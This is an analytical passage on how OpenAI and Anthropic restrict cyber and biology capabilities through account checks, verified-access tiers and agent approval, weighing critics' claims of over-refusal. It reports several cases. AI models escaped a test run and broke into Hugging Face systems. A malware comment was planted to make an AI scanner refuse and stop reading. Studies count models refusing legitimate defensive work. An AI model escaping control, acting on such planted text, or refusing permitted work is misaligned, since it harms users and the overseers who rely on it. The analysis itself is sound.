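- With identifiers, OpenAI can withdraw access from the one user, who loses seven days. Nobody else loses any.

Identifiers also make it clearer whether flags come from one user or many. Suppose 50 of the honest users draw one false flag each during the week, while the suspicious user draws 50 flags. Without identifiers, OpenAI sees 100 flags from one customer and has to work out from the content whether they have a common source. With identifiers, it sees one user with 50 flags and 50 users with one flag each. A large customer that doesn't send identifiers could in principle reach a threshold through false flags alone, if OpenAI's thresholds don't allow for the amount of traffic.

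If the company had zero data retention, OpenAI would also block each of the user's suspicious requests as it arrived. The company would probably notice the problem sooner, but some of its honest users would see errors too.

In *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, Alvarez (2025) reported that Microsoft's Azure service, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, had blocked his platform's entire resource. He suspected that medical students had uploaded study material with explicit medical terms, and he had expected Azure to deny only the offending request. The cause is unconfirmed, and Azure applies its own rules, but identifiers are meant to prevent this kind of block.

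Identifiers also have limits. For visitors who are not logged in, OpenAI suggests sending a session ID, but a blocked visitor can presumably get a new one by starting a new session. A blocked user can also open another account, so OpenAI asks its customers to prevent that. If violations continue, the whole organisation can still lose access. Hashing keeps the user's name from OpenAI, but identifiers still reduce privacy because they are meant to link each person's requests to each other.

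### Stricter refusals for accounts rated high risk

OpenAI can also make GPT-6 Astra itself refuse more requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. In cybersecurity, Astra then refuses most of the dual-use work it would normally do. OpenAI also gives its monitoring systems more context on these accounts so they can catch misuse spread over several conversations.

Applying a stricter setting to an account gives OpenAI an option between leaving the account alone and suspending it. A user rated high risk by mistake can still use Astra for everything outside the restricted subjects. The model also refuses requests itself, which avoids the wait for a second system. But unless OpenAI tells the user that the stricter setting is on, the user will probably take the refusals for Astra's normal behaviour and have no reason to appeal.

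The evidence that the stricter setting works is thin. In biology, Astra responds safely to 97.7% of test prompts at that setting. OpenAI gives no matching figure for the harmless biology questions it refuses there, and a boundary that refused everything would score 100%. At the normal setting, where both kinds of figure exist, the trained refusals improved a great deal and the cost was small:

| Biology test prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
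|---|---|---|
| Severe: answered safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: answered safely | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless: not wrongly refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |

The outside evaluator SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards on and found a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests. Astra refused 4.7% of them, up from 1% for Sol. It also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%. These results come from test prompts rather than ordinary traffic, but they suggest that someone working in biology would notice the change even without a high-risk rating.

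The system card also reports tests of the monitor that decides whether to block an answer. OpenAI used deliberately hard cases: borderline conversations from real traffic, examples chosen by its investigators and synthetic examples. OpenAI says the reasoning model in the second stage performed comparably to GPT-5.5. Scores on these cases are useful for comparing versions of the monitor, but they don't measure the share of all misuse it catches.

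### What the checks cost

OpenAI's help articles, its API guides and the safeguards section of the Astra system card don't give figures for how long a check takes, what share of traffic goes through the checks or what share of accounts is under account-wide checks. They say only that an answer can take longer than usual and, in the cybersecurity guide, that OpenAI expects its API safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic".

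This is a serious gap, because the argument for extra checks assumes that a delay hurts the user less than a weaker answer would. That is probably true for a single question, but it is less clear for agents, which make many requests in a row. If an account-wide check added five seconds to each request, an agent that made 200 requests one after another would finish almost 17 minutes later, even if its task had nothing to do with security. If the real figure is half a second, the total delay is under two minutes and hardly matters.

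OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 partly to find out whether legitimate users could still do normal work "reliably and efficiently", according to a launch statement quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*. Figures for the typical wait and the wait in the slowest 5% of cases would largely answer that question.

Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would create more friction at launch than it intended in the long run. It said they might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same warning.

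Some of these interruptions are triggered by the model's actions rather than by suspicion of the user. Astra also has a monitor for misaligned actions, which are things the user did not ask for, such as deleting data or moving it without permission. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions while the agent works, so it adds no wait unless it intervenes. When it does, it can pause or end the conversation. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review what happened and resume, but on the API the task stops for good, so a false alarm near the end of a long task could waste hours of work. Customers with zero data retention may not get a detailed explanation, because OpenAI has promised not to keep their data.

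*Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises several complaints on Codex's public issue tracker about the effects on innocent activity. Users reported that words such as "token", "secrets" and "scan" triggered flags whatever the purpose, that a flag in one session affected later, unrelated sessions, and that logging out did not clear the flag. These users were guessing at the cause, and people whose requests go through normally don't file reports. The claim that flags persist is more credible than the claim about keywords because it matches what OpenAI says about account-wide checks.

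In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a cybersecurity recruiter reports that OpenAI deactivated their account for cyber abuse after they used ChatGPT to screen candidates' CVs. The CVs mentioned penetration testing and exploit development as past work. Nobody has verified the story, but it is consistent with the weakness of pattern evidence. A recruiter who screens CVs all day sends dozens of documents full of attack terms, and each one would add to the apparent pattern.

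### Correcting a mistaken limit

If a single request is wrongly flagged, the user loses one answer and can ask again. A mistaken flag on an account lasts longer, and OpenAI offers no quick way to remove it. The thumbs-down button sends feedback about a single response, but according to OpenAI's June article, it does not immediately lift account-level checks. For repeated mistakes, the user has to write to support and describe the task without including proprietary data, which may be awkward if proprietary code triggered the flag.

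The forum posts describe failed appeals. The recruiter's appeal was rejected with what looked like a form reply, and the recruiter doubted that a person had read it. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a Codex user complained that the warning did not identify the activity behind it. A similar thread, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, asks OpenAI to give enough detail for developers to learn from a warning, and one participant reports that an appeal did not change the decision. People whose appeals succeed have less reason to post, so these accounts can't show how often appeals fail, but they all report that users were not told what they had done wrong.

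OpenAI has a reason to be vague, since a precise explanation would also help an attacker learn which step to disguise. The company already withholds parts of its internal safeguards report for that reason. It could still name the conversation and the general rule without revealing how the classifier works.

OpenAI concedes in the Astra system card that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and may flag valuable defensive work. In its defense, the company says that it is still calibrating the safeguards, that most of the limits are temporary, and that a notice about extra checks does not mean it has found a violation. Its main remedy is trusted access for verified defenders.

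This is a reasonable answer for a penetration tester, provided that the application goes through. Vaughan reports that OpenAI's verification process was at times blocked for the same accounts that were being falsely flagged. Trusted access does much less for people outside the security field. The recruiter does no security work that OpenAI could verify, and a developer whose interface code is flagged has no reason to apply. In managed workspaces, trusted access covers only approved internal users, and OpenAI does not let companies extend it to customers or third parties.

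## The case for deciding by who is asking: verified users and human approval

With fallback and extra checks, providers judge users mainly by what they send. Supporters of verified access think this is the wrong evidence for dual-use work, because an engineer testing their company's server and an intruder attacking it can send identical requests. A provider can instead ask users in advance who they are, whom they work for and what they have permission to test, then loosen the safeguards only for those it believes.

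Both companies have argued for deciding by who is asking. In June 2026 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber abilities, and that as far as it knew, no one else had either. In the meantime, it planned to admit more vetted organisations. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public behind a filter that was strong but, by design, imprecise.

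In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI wrote that opening access further would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. A passport or business registration establishes only who the user is. To judge the targets and authorisation, the provider mostly depends on what the applicant declares and on monitoring afterwards.

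Vetting users provides evidence that a count of their flagged requests can't. A penetration tester and an attacker may both ask about exploits all week, but only the tester is likely to have an accredited employer and a history of published findings. Suppose 1,000 people apply, ten of them attackers, and reviewers admit 90% of the honest applicants and 10% of the attackers. They would admit 891 honest applicants and one attacker, and turn away 99 honest applicants. Attackers would fall from one in 100 applicants to about one in 900 admitted users, but the attacker who got in would face looser safeguards.

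Whether that is a good trade depends on the two error rates, which neither company gives on its programme pages. The nearest available figure is the number of Glasswing members, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) puts at about 50 at launch and 150 more in June. That count doesn't show how many others wanted to join.

### One request at three levels of access

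OpenAI's May post shows how GPT-5.5 handled a request almost the same as the engineer's, for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. For an ordinary user, GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat or declined and offered a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. For a member of Trusted Access for Cyber, the same model built a vulnerable demonstration server and an exploit that worked on it.

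A second prompt was a request to test the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 declined even for the trusted member and suggested checks that don't involve an attack. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for a smaller group of approved users, wrote a program to attack the live target and reported that it had broken into a local test service. OpenAI says it trained this first Cyber model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to make it much more skilled.

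OpenAI chose these examples, so they don't show how reliably the levels differ. But they do show that at the highest level, OpenAI's approval of the user took the place of evidence about the target. Nothing in the second prompt indicated that the user owned the website or had permission to attack it.

### Getting into OpenAI's programme

OpenAI has since made Trusted Access part of Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products, and divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red. According to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*, Blue turns off some of the main models' safeguards for defensive work, while Red lets members "go on offense" with a specialised model.

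Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, protect the account with a physical security key and pass an identity check. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count as a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing individual members until October 1, 2026 to meet these requirements.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for organisations. An administrator submits a form, and the verification company Persona checks the business. OpenAI then makes its own assessment and decides which tier, if any, the organisation may use. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI says it considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion requires OpenAI to judge social value as well as check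 identity.

The tier also determines which models a member can use with looser safeguards. As of the end of November 2026, Blue is enough for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra and the newer 6.1 and 6.2 models require Red or, in some cases, Blue membership within an organisation that has Red. The most permissive model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. OpenAI had planned to let Blue members use Astra for advanced cyber work and says it is still working on this. Until then, an independent researcher whose identity OpenAI has verified can still face the ordinary safeguards on its strongest models.

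### Getting into Anthropic's programme

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with a single level of access. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who was blocked by the safeguards one morning and approved by Anthropic that afternoon. Since October, the program has had three tiers (Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access), and the higher tiers require much more from applicants.

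Every applicant describes their security work. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can submit one strong piece of proof in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. A company's internal red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, must show that the company runs a serious security programme, that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and that the team has relevant credentials or past work.

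| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens up | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Malware analysis, sorting and checking vulnerabilities, testing patches | Identity check and security key for individuals; business check for companies | None stated |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | Separate eligibility decision; single sign-on | None stated |
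| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, validating vulnerabilities | Photo ID; registration details for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | The above, plus accreditation or proof of past work, and staff background checks | Two weeks, now running late |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Offensive tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Proof of authority to test such systems, and of work that Red Team Access blocks | None |

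The case for human approval depends on a person weighing each application, but it isn't clear how often this happens in the lower tiers. When an application is approved the same afternoon, a person may have read it quickly, or the checks may have been largely automatic. Anthropic promises an in-depth review of every organisation only for Specialized Access, where it works with the US government.

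Some of the evidence is also self-reported, with organisations attesting that they use multi-factor login, control their devices and run background checks. Anthropic's developer console enforces some of these requirements by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings meet the tier's rules, but it can't confirm that an employer checked someone's criminal record.

Anthropic may turn an organisation down because its main business isn't defence or because Anthropic can't confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the model's abilities or a government could compel access to them. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A company that has honest intentions and is who it claims to be could therefore still be turned down because of where it operates or whom it serves.

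Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. An organisation that requests a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while Anthropic considers the rest of its request.

### How far approval extends

*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (Anthropic, September 2, 2026), an approval letter, shows the terms of the earlier single-level programme. Anthropic exempted one organisation ID from its default blocks on dual-use work such as basic penetration testing. It limited the exemption to the uses described in the application and reserved the right to narrow or revoke it. Anthropic still blocked ransomware, mass data theft and command-and-control infrastructure, which attackers use to direct hacked machines.

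The letter includes a date, an account ID and a reference number but does not restate the approved uses. Anyone checking whether a test was within scope would also need the application. Members of the current programme can download their application as a PDF.

In the current programme, Anthropic also prohibits denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference in every tier, along with any request made with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI's May list of prohibited uses of GPT-5.5 for trusted members included credential theft and attacks on third-party systems. Both companies limit every tier and warn that members may still have legitimate work refused.

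The two companies define the approved user differently. OpenAI ties approval to a person or service, an organisation and project, a model and a product. Looser safeguards stay off until an administrator enables them, and in Codex the member usually has to switch them on too. Anthropic's Defense Access has no user limit by default, and on the Team plan it automatically applies to everyone in the organisation. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25, with every administrator counted. An organisation that exceeds its limit in the developer console loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

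Approval normally covers only the customer's own security work, which is an obstacle for consultancies because they work mostly for clients. Anthropic requires them to get a second approval for each service they sell, and aims to decide in about a week. A firm that applied first for Red Team Access and then for its service would wait about three weeks even if Anthropic met both targets. The firm's own staff must operate the model, and clients may receive only finished work. OpenAI has a separate partner programme with a similar arrangement for managed services, in which the partner's trained staff operate the model.

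Both companies can withdraw access. Anthropic may do so at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An individual Daybreak member can lose approval by removing a security key. The member then has to verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success, even if they put the key back. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

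Members can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised but required those users to reapply under the current rules.

### Mythos and Fable as one model under different rules

Anthropic's decision to sell one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos best illustrates the argument for verified access. The company does not have to train a weaker model for the public or a more dangerous one for defenders.

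The benchmark scores in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* give some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic gives scores only for Mythos, so the comparison leaves out the effect on specialists, for whom the safeguards matter most.

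Mythos also has restrictions. The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester using Mythos is still subject to the biology ones. In effect, there is a single model with a separate setting for each subject, which Anthropic adjusts according to what each customer has proved.

Anthropic has also widened access to Mythos. Mythos Preview went to about 50 participants at first. Every tier of the current programme includes Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, so an approved individual on a Pro subscription can use them by paying for extra usage. Anthropic now relies heavily on the identity check to control access, which it used to do by limiting Mythos to a short list of partners.

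### Verification in biology

Life scientists apply for looser biology safeguards through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which also covers Mythos 5.2. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the program as invite-only in September, but Anthropic now tells researchers they can apply. Anthropic's Mythos page does not list the evidence the company wants or a target time for decisions, so an applicant knows much less in advance than a security team does.

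A check that someone is a scientist may only determine whether they can get a subscription. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers a plan with credits to labs whose applicant is a principal investigator, or equivalent, at an academic or nonprofit institution. A virologist who passes this check would still need to go through the verification programme to get looser safeguards.

OpenAI gives the institution an even larger role. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI looks at indicators such as their biosafety and security controls. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some beneficial research. Under the terms in its *Trusted access for biology research*, customers may do only work that their institution has authorised and their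 application describes. The range of permitted work is broad and includes vaccine development, clinical work and supervised teaching.

Relying on institutions makes sense where a lab has safety staff and procedures that a provider can examine, but an independent biologist has little comparable evidence to offer. A scientific career also doesn't establish what someone intends to do. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. This is a good reason to keep monitoring people after approving them, though it doesn't mean that vetting failed, since many scientists use ordinary accounts.

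### The June 2026 order on foreign access

In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls directing Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, including Americans.

This is less surprising for Fable, which anyone could use, because an email address, a payment card and an internet connection don't establish nationality. The suspension of Mythos 5 is more revealing because only a small group of vetted partners had access. Anthropic presumably knew which organisations they were, but a US company's security team may well include foreign nationals. Vetting the organisations had not established each user's nationality, which the order depended on.

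Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, while it restored Mythos 5 only for approved US organisations and trusted partners. To enforce the Mythos 5 restriction, Anthropic now had to check a list of organisations, which it was equipped to do.

Anthropic's current verification programmes would probably not solve the original problem. A passport proves an individual's nationality, but Anthropic also accepts driving licences, many of which don't record it. For organisations, Anthropic verifies the business and the person applying, and administrators then add the other users. To comply with the same order without another general shutdown, Anthropic would need to know every user's nationality and keep that information up to date. For a public model, this would mean asking everyone for identity documents, including people who only want help with a spreadsheet.

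### Stolen accounts and excluded defenders

An approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one because it has looser safeguards. This explains the emphasis on physical keys, which are much harder to steal through a fake login page than passwords. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also normally accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen API key (the code that lets software use the account) would not work from any other address.

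The protection is weaker at the lower tiers. Until December 15, 2026, Anthropic's Defense Access allows API keys that last up to seven days, so someone who stole a new key could use it for a week unless someone noticed. Physical keys also don't stop a dishonest employee or an intruder who controls a computer that is already signed in. Only monitoring after approval can catch those cases. The provider then has to tell a defender's exploit from an attacker's again, but this time it can compare the exploit with the user's stated purpose.

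Strict account security can also lock out honest users. A Daybreak member who loses every sign-in method must wait 48 hours after entering a recovery key. Without a recovery key, the member may lose the account permanently.

Small firms and independent researchers have a stronger complaint. Neither company lets individuals apply for its offensive tiers, although bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, may need exploits to prove their findings. A small testing firm without one of Anthropic's preferred proofs must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. A capable consultant working alone would not meet those requirements, though the consultant's firm could still qualify with a recent credit for finding a flaw. Researchers who publish under a pseudonym would have to reveal their identity to the provider, and Daybreak isn't available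 in every region.

This exclusion is partly deliberate, because an organisation with a reputation and a legal address has more to lose from misuse. But the exclusion also favours defenders who are already well resourced. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in the industry, with AI companies helping to decide who has it. A rejected security firm may have to compete with approved ones, and the AI company that rejected it has little obligation to explain why.

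Both companies have tried to soften this. Anthropic admits individuals to Defense Access, and ordinary users of either company's models can still review and patch code. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites infrastructure operators, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software to apply for subsidised access. Credits lower the price but don't guarantee approval, and a nonprofit still has to pass the same kind of review.

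### Approving actions inside the customer's organisation

Admission to a programme can also give a customer false confidence. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, argues that a vendor's decision to admit a business doesn't show that the business is ready to use the model. OpenAI similarly notes in its guidance that Trusted Access controls which models a customer can use, but the customer still has to configure its tools and define what each security test may touch.

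Human approval matters most for agents, which can run an exploit as well as write one. An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, change a file or contact another system. OpenAI advises customers to check each proposed call against the approved scope before running it. Software should deny unauthorised actions and pause ambiguous or high-risk ones until a person approves them. Separate limits on files and network connections should hold even if this check fails.

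Suppose the engineer's agent is allowed to test only one staging server, a copy of the real system that customers don't use. The agent can scan that server, but its attempt to contact a supplier's server is denied. It then proposes to run the exploit in a way that might crash a database shared with the live website. The scope neither clearly allows nor forbids this, so the agent waits for someone who knows the system to decide. OpenAI advises against running the action if nobody is available, which is known as failing closed.

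This arrangement fills a gap left by the provider's vetting. OpenAI can verify that the engineer works for a real company, but it probably can't tell, as someone inside the company can, that the staging server shares a database with the live one. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also tells customers to name, before starting, who will run the first task and who will review it.

The weakness of human approval is that people who approve a long series of harmless requests may start approving them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. OpenAI's guidance gives no figures for how often reviewers catch a bad action. If an agent made 200 tool calls in a task and each needed a 30-second approval, the reviewer would spend 100 minutes on approvals. If software settled the clear cases and paused only 20 calls, the reviewer would need ten minutes and would have more reason to read each one.

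Suppose one paused action in 1,000 is harmful. After 50 such tasks, a reviewer who approved everything without reading would have been right 999 times in 1,000, and a careful reviewer's log would differ by a single refusal. So neither a high approval rate nor a name beside every action shows whether the reviewer read the requests. A company could find out by occasionally inserting a harmless test action that is plainly out of scope and seeing whether the reviewer stops it.

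Failing closed adds to the pressure to widen an agent's scope. An agent that reaches a doubtful step at midnight may sit idle until morning. If a team loses several nights this way, the obvious fix is to widen the scope until the agent stops asking for approval.

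## The case that these safeguards cost defenders more than attackers

Fallback gives honest users weaker answers, extra checks make them wait, and vetting requires an application form. Critics in the security industry argue that honest users bear most of the burden. Defenders work to deadlines and follow both their employer's rules and the provider's terms. An attacker can use a stolen account, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching. On this view, a filter on hosted models slows defenders every working day, while attackers lose little more than the time it takes to set up another tool.

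In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) coined that term for the friction that arises when safeguards built for the general public hinder legitimate security work. For instance, if a model refuses to unscramble malware, the analyst has to do it by hand, which may take too long during a live attack. Bianco thinks the penalty was worth accepting while hosted models were far ahead of open-weight models, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap. The post includes no measurements, and Cisco sells security products.

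The evidence that defenders are short of time is better. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports data from the security company CrowdStrike on exploited flaws with public test code. Attackers attacked 91% of them within 48 hours. The figure excludes flaws that nobody exploited, but defenders can't tell in advance which those will be. Anthropic's fastest target for a vetting decision is also two days, so a team that applies only when a flaw becomes public may hear back too late.

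### The Hugging Face investigation

The critics' best example comes from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of its production infrastructure and left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading models on commercial APIs, but the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

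Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own hardware. They finished in hours what they say would usually take days.

Here the victim of an attack needed help and plainly had the right to examine its own logs. Bianco writes that the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't say by how much. The switch also helped by keeping the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". That concession carries some weight because Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and so has a commercial reason to argue the opposite.

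The case is much weaker evidence about attackers. Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, explains that the intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from an OpenAI test run with reduced cyber refusals. No criminal had got round a filter or turned to an open-weight model. If anything, the break-in illustrates what closed models can do when their safeguards are relaxed.

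### Reports from engineers and biologists

In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards*, a blog post from November 2026, a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they worked on. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer also describes earlier attempts to check whether published exploit code would work against their own services. Those attempts ended with a switch to an older model, which also resisted.

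The engineer knew about Anthropic's verification programme but objected to waiting for days, providing an identity document and losing any exemption from data retention. GLM 5.3, offered by a European host, confirmed the flaw, helped to fix it and checked the repair. This is one angry account, and it doesn't name the Claude model involved. But the safeguards blocked a repair, which ordinary users are supposed to be able to make.

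Other practitioners describe the same problem. The security researcher Matt Suiche says in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* that asking for secure code is enough to get a user downgraded. Katie Moussouris, who founded a company that sells help with managing vulnerabilities, argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. In an earlier Luta Security post, she wrote that developers can't remove a model's ability to find, fix and test flaws without making it worse at repairing them.

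Some of the evidence cited in this debate is weaker than it looks. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* covers an open letter whose signatories include Moussouris and executives of several security vendors. The letter protested the US government's export ban in June, not Anthropic's filters. SiliconANGLE reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, cited a single developer's claim that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that American models had declined to work on.

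Biologists have complained too. Mike Famulare, who studies disease modelling at a Gates Foundation institute, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session on his account. In one session he had typed only "hello" and, according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'*, had no files or project content loaded, so something other than his message probably set off the classifier. The August rewrite narrowed the filter but still left Fable unusable for professional research in biology, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Complaints like Famulare's show that the blocks happen, but not how much research they delayed.

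### A count from a cyber defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 single-turn conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was therefore legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them overall, with rates of 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3.

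Refusals were most common in work that defenders can least do without:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening systems against attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Stating a defensive purpose didn't help. Users who mentioned their authorisation or the competition were refused more often (21.8%) than those who did not (11.6%). Because people may explain themselves more when a request is already delicate, the researchers rewrote the same requests without the claims of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks.

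The study has serious limits. The models date from 2024, before Anthropic put live classifiers on its models, so the refusals came from training, not from the systems this debate is mostly about. The researchers found refusals by searching for set phrases, which over-counted them. In a sample of 200 responses, the search labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%. If the same ratio held throughout, the overall rate would be about 8.5%, but it may not hold, because the sample clearly had a far higher share of refusals than the full set. The 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis is especially doubtful, because one of the search phrases was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might well include.

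Campbell and colleagues also planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have come closer to measuring harm, but they give no result. The count also covers only defenders, so it can't show that attackers lose less.

A growing number of people are exposed to such refusals. In a 2026 SANS Institute survey of 536 practitioners, 61% used AI in red team work, up from a minority a year earlier.

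### When a refusal helps the attacker, or the defender

Attackers have also tried to set off safeguards. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, published by the security vendor ESET, describes a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment that had no effect when the script ran but asked for help of a kind that AI models refuse to give. ESET's researchers think it was meant to make an AI scanner refuse and stop reading before it reached the malicious part.

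ESET doesn't show that the trick worked. A company could make it less effective by treating a refusal as a warning and passing the file to another tool or a person. But if a scanner records a refusal as "nothing found", the safeguard helps malware avoid detection.

A refusal can also give defenders useful information. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that defenders treat a triggered safeguard as a sign of a problem they can investigate. If a safeguard triggers while a model is reviewing one part of a program, that part may deserve a closer look. CrowdStrike sells security products and, according to Villamil's *Frontier AI gap drives CrowdStrike SafeMind security models* (2026), is developing its own security model with Nvidia.

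An attacker who reviews the same program gets the same hint. Moussouris makes this point, calling the presence or absence of a refusal a likely "info leak". The leak is smaller when the filter has many false positives, such as one that fires at "hello". A more accurate classifier would interrupt fewer honest users, but each refusal would also give an attacker more information.

### Whether attackers can simply go elsewhere

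Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western cybersecurity agencies that it is no longer possible to keep powerful offensive AI from malicious users. Applied to filters, this displacement argument needs three premises:

- an adequate substitute for the restricted model exists;
- attackers know about it;
- switching to it costs them little.

**An adequate substitute.** Several groups measured the cybersecurity gap between open-weight and closed models during 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched open-weight models with closed ones of similar ability and compared their release dates. Barry made a similar comparison in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together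 in July and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K-News reported on a November test by Vals AI in *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026).

| Test | Open-weight model | Compared with closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Level with models released 4 months earlier |
| AISI, simulated 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Level with a model released just under 7 months earlier |
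| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Level with the best models of 6–7 months earlier |
| UK AISI and CAISI, exploit development | Kimi K3 | 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models |
| Vals AI, reported by K-News | DeepSeek | Slightly behind OpenAI's restricted cyber model |

The score for Kimi K3 comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A lag of a few months can cover a large difference in ability. TechInformed reports that on 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated network attack, but nobody was defending the network. The Vals result looks out of line with the others, but tests differ in difficulty, and one that is fairly easy for both models will show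 a small gap.

The closed models have also improved. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

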